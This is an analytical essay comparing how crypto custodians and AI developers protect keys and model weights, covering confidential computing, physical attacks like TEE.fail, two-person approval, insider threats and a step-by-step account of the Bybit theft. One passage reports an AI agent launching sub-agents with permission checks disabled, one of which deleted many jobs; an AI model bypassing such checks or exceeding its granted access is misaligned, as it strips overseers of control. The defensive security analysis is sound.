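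Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an enclave gets the key that decrypts a model's weights. When the enclave starts, the hardware takes fingerprints of the software loaded into it, and the enclave generates a temporary public and private key. The hardware then signs a document containing the fingerprints and the temporary public key, using a signing key that only genuine hardware should have. The enclave sends this document to the developer's key service, which checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones. If both checks pass, the service encrypts the weights key with the temporary public key and sends it to the enclave. Only the enclave has the private key needed to decrypt the weights key, which it then uses to decrypt the weights.

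Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out that weights and customers' prompts also pass through the accelerators' memory, so an enclave on the main processor isn't enough. NVIDIA runs a service that checks signed evidence from the main processor and the accelerator together. The check usually happens once, at startup, so it adds no delay to individual requests.

Large models also need protected links between the accelerators that share a copy of the weights. The 2025 design paper did not cover the security of those links. VentureBeat reports that a rack NVIDIA announced in January 2026 encrypts all the connections among its 72 accelerators and 36 main processors.

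A matching fingerprint identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. Someone has to read the source code and check that it never sends the weights out. The developer and the cloud company can then each build the program from that source and check that their files are identical, which would expose any code added during the build. A careful review has to cover a lot of code, because the enclave may contain an operating system, accelerator drivers and large libraries written by other people.

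An HSM does one small calculation with the key and returns the result, without the key ever leaving the device. With confidential computing, by contrast, the key service releases a key to another machine, which then holds the complete, readable weights for as long as it serves customers. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* accordingly lists vulnerable code inside the enclave among the dangers its technology doesn't cover.

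### How far AI developers have deployed it

RAND's 2024 report strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need SL4 or SL5. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the report's conditions are that the enclave must resist physical attacks, the key to the weights must be created in the enclave and stay there, and the code must be audited and signed in advance.

Anthropic has helped write a detailed design for confidential computing, but it has not said that it runs Claude this way. The ten notable weight-security controls in its February 2026 report don't include confidential computing. Its safety roadmap, updated in October, doesn't mention confidential computing either, though it includes a plan to run models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic redacts parts of both documents, so it may be doing more than it discloses.

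In its 2024 post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI called for confidential computing, which it said "offers the promise" of keeping weights encrypted until they reach the accelerator. The post presents this as a goal for research and investment and does not describe a working system for OpenAI's own models.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, as using confidential computing on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to protect proprietary weights and business data. This is a supplier's statement about a joint product with Dell, and it doesn't establish that every copy of Grok is protected this way. According to Kerner's *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026), the Canadian developer Cohere added confidential computing to its Model Vault product in September 2026. The main selling point is that neither Cohere nor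 the cloud company can read customers' data.

Apple, Google and Meta also run confidential systems for AI requests, according to the forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. These systems, too, mainly promise privacy to users. Protecting prompts requires much of the same hardware as protecting weights, but a company can protect prompts while keeping ordinary copies of its weights elsewhere. The post speculates that OpenAI and Anthropic are probably building something similar.

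The technology works on hardware that companies can already buy. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype that attests both an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 accelerator. The tools for managing weights are less mature. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). A developer that serves one model on several makes of chip, as Anthropic does, also has to secure each of them. Support differs between chips (elsiejang1, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*).

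### What physical attacks revealed

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the enclaves of Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and places a device between the processor and its memory to observe the traffic, according to SecurityWeek. Patterns in the encrypted traffic let the researchers recover secret keys from fully updated machines. Two attacks from earlier that year, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on an older type of memory, but TEE.fail works on current servers. The researchers concluded that it affected nearly all server enclaves on the market.

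The most serious result for AI developers is that some of the recovered keys were those the hardware uses to sign attestation documents. With such a key, the researchers could run work on an accelerator without any protection and still pass NVIDIA's checks. A key service that relied only on attestation could therefore release the weights key to a machine that an attacker fully controls. The developer can reduce the risk by releasing keys only to particular machines in guarded buildings, but it must then trust the data center's staff, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

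Intel (2025) responded that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of its enclaves' protections, and NVIDIA also excludes them. That is defensible for a product meant to stop hackers and curious cloud administrators, most of whom never touch the server. But it leaves a gap against the attackers RAND recommends enclaves to stop, because RAND asks that enclaves at SL4 and SL5 include protection against physical attacks. HSMs validated at level 3 or 4 have to meet tests for physical tampering, so custodians can buy better physical protection for their keys than AI developers can for weights in use.

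The same researchers also broke SGX, the Intel enclave technology that holds some of Fireblocks's key shares. Threshold signing limits the damage, since a thief who extracts one share still can't sign.

### Requests that look authorized

All these tools keep the secret from people who lack permission to use it. They do little to stop someone who obtains that permission or controls the system that makes the requests.

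To misuse a key held in an HSM, a thief needs a login with permission to use it, or control of software that already has such a login. Threshold signing involves several machines, but they don't necessarily check the transfer independently. If three machines sign whatever the same server sends them, a thief who takes over that server gets three partial signatures and therefore a valid transfer. Bybit's signers used hardware wallets that kept their keys secret, but the thieves still got valid signatures from them.

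In confidential computing, the corresponding weak point is the key service's rule for which enclaves to trust, because anyone who can edit that rule can effectively read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a developer that keeps its encrypted weights and its key service in one cloud account. A thief who takes over an administrator's login can find the file, change the rule to include himself and decrypt the weights without attacking an enclave. Old approvals are also dangerous. If the developer retires an enclave program because of a flaw but leaves its fingerprint on the list of trusted enclaves, a thief can start the flawed version and receive the key.

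The developer can run its own key service outside the cloud company's control, but that software is difficult to build and secure. It can also put the key service inside the enclave, as RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 effectively require. For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline, much like a custodian's cold wallet, until a server needs to decrypt the weights.

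A thief who can make a custodian's hardware security module sign a transaction can take the coins, whereas one who can send prompts to an AI developer's protected model gets only answers. To take the model's weights, the thief has to get the decryption key released or make the enclave's own code send the weights out. A custodian therefore has to check every withdrawal, while the developer has fewer requests to guard closely, mainly those that change the approved software or the rule for releasing the key.

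## Requiring several people to approve access

Hardware that keeps a key secret will still use it for anyone with permission, so custodians and AI developers both try to prevent one person from granting that permission alone. Custodians require several people to approve a transfer of coins. AI developers require a second employee to approve a colleague's access to model weights, a rule known as two-party authorization.

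### A withdrawal from request to broadcast

Procedures differ between custodians, but a large withdrawal usually goes through similar steps. Suppose an investment fund wants to send $20 million in bitcoin from its custodian to an exchange. A fund employee logs in and enters the amount and the exchange's address. The custodian's software compares the request with a policy that the fund and the custodian agreed on in advance. A simple policy might look like this:

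| Amount | Approvals besides the requester | Delay before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100,000 | One fund employee | None |
| $100,000 to $5 million | Two fund employees | One hour |
| Over $5 million | Three fund employees and the custodian's own staff | 24 hours |

The policy also allows transfers only to a list of approved addresses that the fund keeps. Adding an address takes a separate request with its own approvals and a waiting period, often a day or two. A thief who steals a login can send coins only to addresses already on the list. This protection fails if an employee adds an address from a forged email, so custodians often confirm new addresses by phone or video call.

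Spending limits have to cover a period of time as well as single transfers. Under the policy above, a thief who controlled three fund employees' accounts could take $50 million in ten transfers of $5 million without triggering the strictest checks. With a cap of $10 million in any 24 hours, the same theft would take four days.

During the delay, the custodian notifies other people at the fund, and any of them can cancel the transfer before it becomes irreversible. Exchanges can't make their customers wait a day, so they let software approve ordinary withdrawals from hot wallets and rely more on limits.

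The key holders sign next, and a multisignature wallet moves coins only when *m* of its *n* keys have signed. In Bitcoin, the wallet's address commits to a short script containing the public keys and the number *m*, and every computer on the network counts the valid signatures before accepting a transfer. In Ethereum, a smart contract counts them, so the wallet also depends on the contract's code. Threshold signing can enforce a similar rule with shares of a single key.

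A small calculation shows why this helps. Suppose each of five key holders has a 5% chance of losing control of their key to a thief in a given year, and that these events are independent. In a 3-of-5 wallet, the thief needs at least three keys, which has a probability of

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

The annual risk falls from 1 in 20 with a single key to about 1 in 860. The custodian can also lose any two keys and still move the coins.

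However, the estimated risk is this low mainly because the calculation assumes independence. If there is also a 1% chance that a thief takes over software that all five people use, the total risk rises to about 1.1%, nearly ten times as high. Bybit's signers shared this kind of weakness.

Ronin, the network robbed in 2022, had a bridge that required signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that approved transfers. One company, Sky Mavis, ran four of them and still had permission to obtain a fifth signature, left over from a temporary arrangement that had ended months earlier. The thieves broke into Sky Mavis, got all five signatures, and took more than $600 million.

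Custodians therefore try to divide duties among employees as well as dividing keys. The employee who drafts a transfer should not approve it, and neither the drafter nor the approvers should be able to change the approval policy on their own. Changing the policy should take at least as many approvals as the largest transfer it governs. Otherwise, a thief could use fewer approvals to raise the transfer limits and then steal the funds. Finally, someone who did not draft the transfer compares the signed version with the original request before broadcasting it. The custodian can discard the transfer at any time before it is broadcast.

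### A request for access to model weights

Anthropic's record of changes to its safety policy (2026) includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 to remove persistent, high-privilege access. An employee who needs the model weights would give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware login key and get another employee's approval. The access would be temporary and come with as few permissions as possible. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report confirms that a second employee has to approve requests for weights and other sensitive resources, but part of that description is missing from the public version.

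Suppose a model gives wrong answers on one group of servers. An engineer who needs to find out why requests access to those servers and explains the problem. The engineer's hardware key helps confirm who sent the request. The key stores a separate private key for each website and signs a random number from the site together with the site's domain name. A fake login page has a different domain, so a signature made there doesn't work on the real site.

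After the second employee approves, other controls limit how the engineer can use the access. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved can log in to systems containing weights. Employee devices run only programs on an approved list. This restriction can block malware that an employee opens by mistake, but it does less against someone who misuses a permitted program, since a tool for copying files can also copy weights.

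Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, which limits how long stolen credentials are useful. An attacker could still send out several terabytes in an hour on a fast connection, so this control depends heavily on the egress limits.

An attacker may also be able to reach the weights without requesting access. Servers load a model automatically, and anyone who can change the servers' code could make them copy the model somewhere else. Anthropic's 2024 plan therefore calls for mandatory review of production code, and for the security team to review infrastructure changes.

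### What each approval covers

Approving a transfer is a much narrower decision than approving access to weights:

| | Transfer of coins | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the approver can check | Amount and destination | Who is asking, for which system and why |
| What the approval permits | One transfer | Anything the granted permissions allow |
| When it ends | When the network records the transfer | When the access expires |
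| Possible loss from one bad approval | The amount of the transfer | The whole model |

A signature can't be reused to repeat a transfer. In Bitcoin, the signed message specifies which coins to spend, and in Ethereum it includes a counter that increases with each transfer. By contrast, an engineer with an hour's access to weights can do many things. The colleague who approves the request can judge whether the reason is plausible but can't know what the engineer, or a thief controlling the engineer's laptop, will do next.

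The contrast is less sharp in practice. Custodians also approve policy changes and software updates, which can affect every later transfer. Developers can make some approvals more like those for a withdrawal. For example, to send a new model to a data center, staff could approve one file, identified by its fingerprint, and one destination. Anthropic's 2024 plan also calls for research tools that work without direct access to weights, which should reduce the number of broad requests.

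Both kinds of approval depend on people reading what they approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, prompts employees to approve certain commands before it runs them. Anthropic judges this review weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. Employees probably become less careful because nearly all commands are harmless. Most users also approve code changes and simple commands automatically. Requests for weights are presumably rarer and get more attention, but an employee who has approved hundreds of legitimate withdrawals or access requests could also become less careful.

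AI agents raise a further problem because they can act under an employee's permissions. rud.is describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that it says would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. Nothing indicates that the agents touched model weights, but the incident shows that agents can cause damage after a person has legitimately obtained access.

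### Insiders and how firms screen them

A 3-of-5 wallet has only five key holders, but other people can affect its transfers. Programmers write the software that drafts transactions, administrators manage logins, and support staff can learn which customers are worth attacking. Anthropic's public description of its controls on access to model weights doesn't include the number of employees who can request access.

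Firms can check a candidate's identity, work history and criminal record before hiring, then limit what the new employee can access. Anthropic's 2024 plan includes several clearance levels, permissions based on role and a program that encourages staff to report insider risks. It does not describe how the company vets candidates.

Remote hiring makes identity checks harder. North Korean IT workers apply for jobs under stolen or borrowed identities, and helpers in the United States keep the workers' company laptops online so that the workers appear to be in the country. In June 2025, US prosecutors charged four North Koreans in connection with remote jobs at a blockchain company in Atlanta and a token company in Serbia. Prosecutors allege that two of them stole about $915,000 in cryptocurrency. One allegedly took $740,000 of this by changing the code of two of his employer's smart contracts.

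Neither employer was a major custodian, but the method matters for larger firms too. A programmer who can change the code that controls coins doesn't need to hold a key to steal them. Background checks may miss someone using another person's identity, so code changes also need a second person's approval.

Bribery avoids the hiring process by targeting people who already have access. Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customer data, which affected nearly 70,000 customers. The criminals wanted the data so they could impersonate Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their coins. They demanded $20 million from the company, which refused to pay and estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million. Separating support work from the wallets limited the damage, because the agents had no access to private keys and couldn't move customers'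 coins.

AI developers also give outside workers access to valuable systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors used Anthropic's platforms for human feedback between May 2025 and April 2026. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw in one platform to get an access key for several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. According to rud.is, they had access to that model for roughly two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that they had not reached any model weights. As at Coinbase, the outside workers misused systems around the main secret without obtaining the secret itself.

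Regular employees have stolen more. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputing software for the benefit of China. According to prosecutors, he copied text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Documents are far smaller than model weights and easier to smuggle out. But Ding's job gave him legitimate access to some of what he took, and requiring a second person's approval is of limited use against someone with a good reason to see the material.

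### The dispute over Anthropic's insiders

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on managing severe risks from its models, defined the ASL-3 safeguards for its more capable models. These safeguards are meant to make Anthropic "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. In 2025 the policy listed corporate espionage teams and employees among the attackers it covered, though Anthropic does not claim to stop every insider who tries to steal weights.

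Until May 14, 2025, Anthropic's policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That day, according to its update page, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as an insider who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Anyone who can make a request under two-party authorization is therefore a sophisticated insider, and Anthropic doesn't promise that the procedure would stop them.

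The definition left open whether an insider has to work for Anthropic. This matters because Amazon, Google and Microsoft operate many of the machines that run Claude, and Google and Microsoft also develop competing models. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) that Anthropic had promised protection against these companies and probably couldn't provide it.

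Habryka starts from the promise to withstand corporate espionage teams, which he takes to include teams at the cloud companies. Claude's weights run in many of those companies' ordinary data centers. He argues that if a senior executive ordered a theft, the team could alter access logs or redirect a delivery of weights to another machine, and would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers. It could then read the weights from a server's memory. For this last step, he cites the paper on confidential inference that Anthropic helped write, which recommends protections that most data centers don't yet have.

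The policy also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop novel attacks. Habryka considered this exception irrelevant because an attacker with physical access wouldn't need a novel attack, and because more than ten companies are as capable as Amazon and Google. He objected that Anthropic's written policy promised more security than the company could provide, but he did not consider its choice to use these data centers especially reckless.

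Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied everywhere the company deployed its models, including on cloud platforms. He declined to discuss particular partners. In a later message, he pointed to the May update that excluded sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that the update put Habryka's scenario outside the policy's scope. He cited the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which counts people with authorized access as insiders even if they work for other organizations. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners.

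Habryka objected that this interpretation would greatly increase the number of people the policy excludes. He had expected 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders, but counting everyone at the cloud companies with access to the relevant machines would give perhaps 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky replied that people outside Anthropic would be a minority of those excluded, because he didn't think thousands of people at its partners had authorized access to weights.

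The two men were using different tests. The policy refers to access to *systems that process* weights, which could include a technician who can reach the server. Karnofsky later said he had meant authorized access to the weights themselves, and that he didn't know why the policy was worded differently. He counted cloud employees who could reach the machines without that authorization among the attackers the policy did cover. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them, though he said he did not know all the details of how it had checked its partners' security.

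That clarification answered much of the question about words but revived Habryka's original objection, because it meant that Anthropic was promising protection against most cloud staff after all. Another participant argued that Amazon's servers provide that protection. Amazon designed its Nitro system so that even its most privileged employees cannot read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in Amazon's claims. This is good evidence that an ordinary administrator could not steal the data, but weaker evidence that the system would stop a team with management's support and unlimited time with the hardware, which could try physical attacks like TEE.fail.

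Habryka estimated a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, but only about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. A company that got caught would face criminal charges and lose its cloud customers' trust. Karnofsky thought the scenario added little to the risks that concerned him most at the time, which came from terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

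Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and published its first risk report under the new version, but the report describes the excluded group inconsistently. One appendix mentions only insiders with persistent access to systems that process weights, while another adds those who can request temporary access. Neither states whether employees of cloud companies count. The August report still excludes sophisticated insiders, according to rud.is, and Anthropic maintains that no frontier developer can yet defend against them.

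## How Bybit's signers came to approve the theft

Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, required more than one employee to approve any transfer from its main Ethereum wallet. On February 21, 2025, three of its executives approved what looked like a routine transfer and unknowingly gave thieves control of the wallet. The thieves had changed a file on a supplier's website. As far as investigators could tell, they never had Bybit's private keys and never broke into its systems. They took about $1.5 billion. Five days later, the FBI blamed the North Korean hackers it calls TraderTraitor in a notice, *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

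### From a developer's laptop to Bybit's screens

Bybit used Safe{Wallet}, free software for multisignature wallets. A smart contract on Ethereum holds the coins and counts the signatures. The supplier, Safe, runs a website that drafts transactions, shows them to the signers and collects their signatures.

The attack began on February 4, when a developer at Safe downloaded what appeared to be a stock-investment simulator, probably after being tricked into it, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The program gave the thieves control of the developer's laptop. Few of Safe's employees had as much access to the company's systems on AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

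heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* explains that Safe required multifactor authentication every 12 hours, so a stolen password would not have been enough. After each login, AWS issues a session token, a temporary credential that the user's computer presents until it expires. The thieves took active tokens from the developer's laptop. They also tried and failed to register their own authentication device, so they had to keep using the developer's sessions. Working during the developer's usual hours made their activity less conspicuous.

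The thieves explored Safe's systems for nearly two weeks. On February 18 they placed two smart contracts on Ethereum for later use. The next day, at 15:29 UTC, they replaced a JavaScript file, part of the program that Safe's website runs in each visitor's browser. The time comes from the security firm Verichains, which Richardson (2025) quotes in *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet*. Some accounts date the change to February 17. According to the chronology in Elastic's *Bit ByBit*, investigators found the thieves' control traffic in Safe's cloud on February 17 but found the altered file in a web archive's copy from February 19, which may explain the discrepancy.

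Bybit hired two security firms, Verichains and Sygnia, to investigate. Sygnia found the altered file in the browser storage of every computer used to sign the transaction, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). Neither firm found a break-in at Bybit. There is good evidence for that conclusion, even though it suited their client. Safe acknowledged that the attack came through its developer's machine, and the web archive's copy of the altered file is public.

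On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) reported that the thieves appeared to have infected several signers' computers. That early explanation was wrong, so some of the advice that followed addresses an attack that did not happen.

### What the signers approved

The altered code did nothing for most of Safe's customers. It became active only for Bybit's wallet and one other address, which Sygnia thinks the thieves controlled. On February 21 Bybit started moving ether, Ethereum's currency, from its cold wallet to a wallet for more frequent use. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, describe what the code did in a signer's browser:

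1. It saved a copy of the intended transfer.
2. It replaced the contents with a transaction that the thieves had written in advance.
3. It sent the replacement to the signer's hardware wallet, a small device that holds the private key and signs with it.
4. It attached the resulting signature to the saved copy of the original transfer and sent both to Safe's servers.

The smart contract accepts signatures only if they all cover the same transaction. The thieves met this condition by writing one fixed replacement transaction into the code, which every signer's browser then substituted for the original. The servers apparently didn't check whether a signature matched the transfer attached to it. Rivas and colleagues therefore think the later signers also saw the original transfer on Safe's website.

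Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, signed last, from his home in Singapore. In a livestream two hours after the theft, he said that he had checked the site's web address and that the page showed the correct destination. He had not checked the transaction on his Ledger hardware wallet before signing, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. Four Pillars, a research firm, reports that he described what the device displayed as "a lot of code."

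The replacement differed from Bybit's usual transfers in every important field:

| Field | Usual transfer of ether | Transaction the executives signed |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Another Bybit wallet | A contract belonging to the thieves |
| Amount of ether | The sum to be moved | 0 |
| Data | Empty | A "transfer" instruction with an address and the number 0 |
| Operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a delegatecall |

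Some hardware wallets display these fields, while others show only a hash of the transaction. Accounts differ on what Bybit's devices showed. Four Pillars describes them as showing hashes, while BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026) says the details on the Ledger would have differed from those on the website but were hard to interpret. In either case, the executives were blind signing, which means approving a transaction without being able to read what it will do.

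Even a signer who could read the fields might have missed the problem. The instruction had the same name and format as an ordinary token transfer, and Bybit had approved a similar delegatecall on January 14 to move tokens. The zero in the amount field was probably the easiest clue to understand, since the executives thought they were moving a large sum of ether.

### How one transaction replaced the wallet's rules

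A Safe wallet consists of two smart contracts. The first, called a proxy, holds the coins but contains very little code. It stores the number of signatures a transaction needs, which was three for Bybit, and the address of the second contract. The second contract contains the code that checks signatures and carries out transactions. Whenever the proxy receives a transaction, it runs the code at the stored address.

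When one contract calls another, the called contract's code normally works on that contract's own stored data. In a delegatecall, the code works on the caller's data instead. Delegatecalls let many wallets share one set of rules, but they also let the borrowed code overwrite anything the wallet has stored.

The thieves' first contract used that ability. Its "transfer" function wrote the address in the instruction into the first storage slot of whichever contract had called it, without transferring anything. In Bybit's proxy, that slot held the address of the wallet's rules.

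At 14:13 UTC the thieves submitted the transaction with the three executives' signatures. The signatures were valid, so the wallet carried out the delegatecall. From then on the proxy followed the rules in the thieves' second contract, which let them withdraw everything without any signatures. They emptied the wallet in five transfers. According to BlockSec, they took 401,346 ether, about 113,000 units of three tokens tied to ether, and 90 units of a dollar stablecoin.

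Two minutes after the transaction, the thieves put a clean file back on Safe's website. About 30 minutes after signing, Zhou learned of the theft from his chief financial officer, he recalled in a New York Times article that the Oman Observer republished as *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025).

### The missing check

Most of Bybit's controls worked as designed. The private keys stayed in the hardware wallets, no executive could have moved the coins alone, and the smart contract carried out the transaction only after verifying three signatures. These controls showed that authorized people had signed, but not that they knew what they were signing.

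Safe's website showed the executives who signed the transaction a readable but false version of it, while the hardware wallet showed accurate details that were hard to read. Bybit needed a program on another computer that could decode the transaction reaching the hardware wallet without relying on Safe's website. The signers could then have seen that they were about to run an unknown contract's code with full power over the wallet.

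Bybit would have had to check the transaction before the last signer approved it. Signatures sent to Safe's servers are effectively public, as Rivas and colleagues point out, and the smart contract accepts a fully signed transaction from anyone. The thieves submitted the transaction themselves, so Bybit couldn't rely on the usual comparison before broadcasting to stop it.

### Why three signers gave little protection

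Shared software weakens a group of signers against deception just as it does against stolen keys. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a thief has a 5% chance of deceiving any one signer, and that success with one doesn't affect the others. The chance of deceiving all three is

0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

Now add a 2% chance that the thief falsifies the website all three signers use, and assume that none of them would notice. The total becomes

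0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0201,

or about 1 in 50. The shared website makes the theft about 160 times as likely. Requiring five signatures instead of three would barely change the result, because one falsified website would deceive all five signers.

A separate check by each signer helps much more. The next table keeps the same assumptions but varies the chance that a signer fails to notice the substitution on an independent display:

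| Chance that each signer misses it | Chance that all three sign |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 50 |
| 50% | 1 in 380 |
| 10% | 1 in 7,000 |

Even a check that fails half the time cuts the risk to about an eighth, but the figures again assume that the signers make mistakes independently. If all three devices show the same unreadable code, the signers are more likely to fail together, and the true figure is closer to the first row.

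### The dispute over blame

Safe first said it remained confident that its official website had not been exploited, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security*. Five days after the theft, it acknowledged the breach of its developer's machine. In its statement, which the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) republished, Safe stressed that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in its smart contracts or source code. That may well be true, but the thieves altered the file the website delivered to customers, so clean source code did not protect anyone who loaded that file.

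CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reports that several security specialists blamed Safe's internal controls. Jameson Lopp, of the wallet company Casa, said that no developer should have production keys on their machine and that several employees should be involved in releasing code. Mudit Gupta, of Polygon Labs, asked why one developer was allowed to change the live website and why nobody was monitoring its files for changes.

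Safe had rules requiring a second person to check changes to its product, according to heise online, but did not explain how the thieves avoided them. The rules may have covered changes to the source code, while the developer's AWS access let the thieves write directly to the storage behind the website. Timestamps and archived copies point to direct tampering with that storage, but Elastic lists Safe's process for publishing its website among the things outsiders don't know.

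Bybit (2025) emphasized that investigators had found no compromise of its infrastructure. Hasu, strategy lead at the crypto research company Flashbots, thought this missed the point because custodians should always assume that a website like Safe's is compromised. He argued that Bybit had no excuse for not verifying a transaction involving more than $1 billion.

Bybit could have known about the danger. Thieves had taken $230 million from the exchange WazirX in July 2024 and $50 million from the lending platform Radiant Capital that October. In both cases, as Trail of Bits recounts, the victims saw one transaction on their screens while signing another. The security researcher Taylor Monahan called the Bybit attack entirely predictable because blind signing was an old problem in the industry, according to Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster*.

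Charles Guillemet, an executive at Ledger, said Safe's product was better suited to hobbyists than to exchanges with billions in deposits. Ledger sells a competing product to businesses and made the hardware wallets that Bybit's executives found hard to read. Safe's chief product officer replied that some of the industry's largest organizations relied on its software. Safe also argued in its March report that verifying transactions was an industry-wide problem, not just a matter of educating users.

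Safe was responsible for the breach that made the theft possible, and better controls on its website might have stopped it. But Hasu's argument is stronger for judging a custodian's security, because Bybit could have checked its transactions without Safe's cooperation, even though it could not guarantee that Safe would never be breached. Zhou told the New York Times that he should have paid more attention to this area.

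### Which fixes would have stopped the theft

Trail of Bits, a security firm, proposed several remedies in *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*. The firm wrote before the forensic findings came out and acknowledged that it was partly guessing at Bybit's practices. Some of its proposals fit the actual theft much better than others.

Computers used only for signing, on a network separate from the office, protect against malware on an executive's laptop. They wouldn't have helped here if they had loaded Safe's website, because even a clean computer would have received the altered file. A verified local copy of the signing software would have worked if Bybit had saved it before February 19, though Bybit would still have needed a safe way to update it. Matt Gleason of the investment firm a16z recommends such copies, according to Four Pillars.

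Trail of Bits recommended running a verification script on a separate computer to calculate the transaction's hash. The signer then compares that hash, character by character, with the one on the hardware wallet. This would very likely have exposed the substitution, because the hash of the intended transfer would not have matched the one on the device. If the script had somehow received the thieves' transaction instead, the hashes would have matched, but the script's output could have shown the unfamiliar recipient and the delegatecall.

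Simulating a transaction shows what it would do, but if signers simulate the transaction shown on a falsified web page, they test only the harmless version. Before the Radiant Capital theft, staff simulated their transactions and found nothing wrong, according to CertiK.

A wallet that blocked delegatecalls would have rejected this transaction. The thieves could have adapted by substituting an ordinary transfer of the ether to their own address, or by using the wallet's normal function for changing its rules. Signers could have recognized either more easily on a hardware wallet than a fake token transfer, but only if they looked. Hong Kong's later ban on smart contracts in cold wallets likewise rules out this method of taking over a wallet, but a signer who doesn't check the recipient can still send coins to a thief.

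Trail of Bits suggested using smart contracts to delay transfers or limit where funds can go. These protections also have to cover changes to the wallet's rules, because thieves could otherwise replace the rules first and remove any delay or address list they contain. BlockSec proposes a delay or a second confirmation for such changes. A day's delay would have helped only if someone had examined the pending transaction. Bybit noticed the theft quickly because the coins were gone, but during a delay they would still have been in the wallet.

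Web pages can include a hash for each file they load, so that the browser rejects any file that doesn't match. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, said this check on Safe's website would have prevented the attack. Rivas and colleagues are more cautious, because thieves who could also edit the page could have replaced the hash. Safe has since made its servers reject signatures that don't match the accompanying transaction. That would have blocked the code the thieves used, but they could have evaded the check by sending the servers the altered transaction and falsifying what the website displayed.

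Four Pillars suggests that signers use separate interfaces, which addresses the shared failure in the calculation above. If one of the three executives had used independent software, that executive would have signed the genuine transfer, and the thieves would have had only two signatures for theirs. To get a third, they would have had to compromise the other software too or find another authorized signer who used Safe's website.

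Bybit could have adopted the script and the separate interfaces without waiting for Safe or the makers of hardware wallets. Both would have taken staff time on every transfer, but Bybit made large transfers from cold storage much less often than it processed customers' withdrawals.

### Approving unread changes at AI developers

AI developers face a similar problem when employees approve changes to software, including the programs that handle model weights. An engineer or an AI agent proposes a change, and the reviewer sees the lines it would add and remove. After approval, automated systems build the new version and install it on the company's servers.

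A reviewer may not be able to tell what a code change will do from the lines on the screen. A one-line change that updates an outside software package from version 4.1 to 4.2 can bring in thousands of lines that no one at the company has read. The program on the servers can also differ from the source code the reviewer approved, as it did on Safe's website.

Confidential computing has an even closer equivalent to blind signing. A reviewer who approves a new program to receive the weights key might see only its fingerprint, a string of 64 characters. The string doesn't show whether the program protects the weights or sends them to a thief. The reviewer would have to trust a colleague's description or rebuild the program from reviewed source code and compare fingerprints.

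AI makes careful reading harder because it now writes much of the code at leading developers. Suppose an engineer uses agents to produce 3,000 lines a day, and a careful reviewer can read 300 lines an hour. Reading everything that engineer produces would take ten hours a day. Engineers would have to skim the code, accept a summary or ask another AI to review it.

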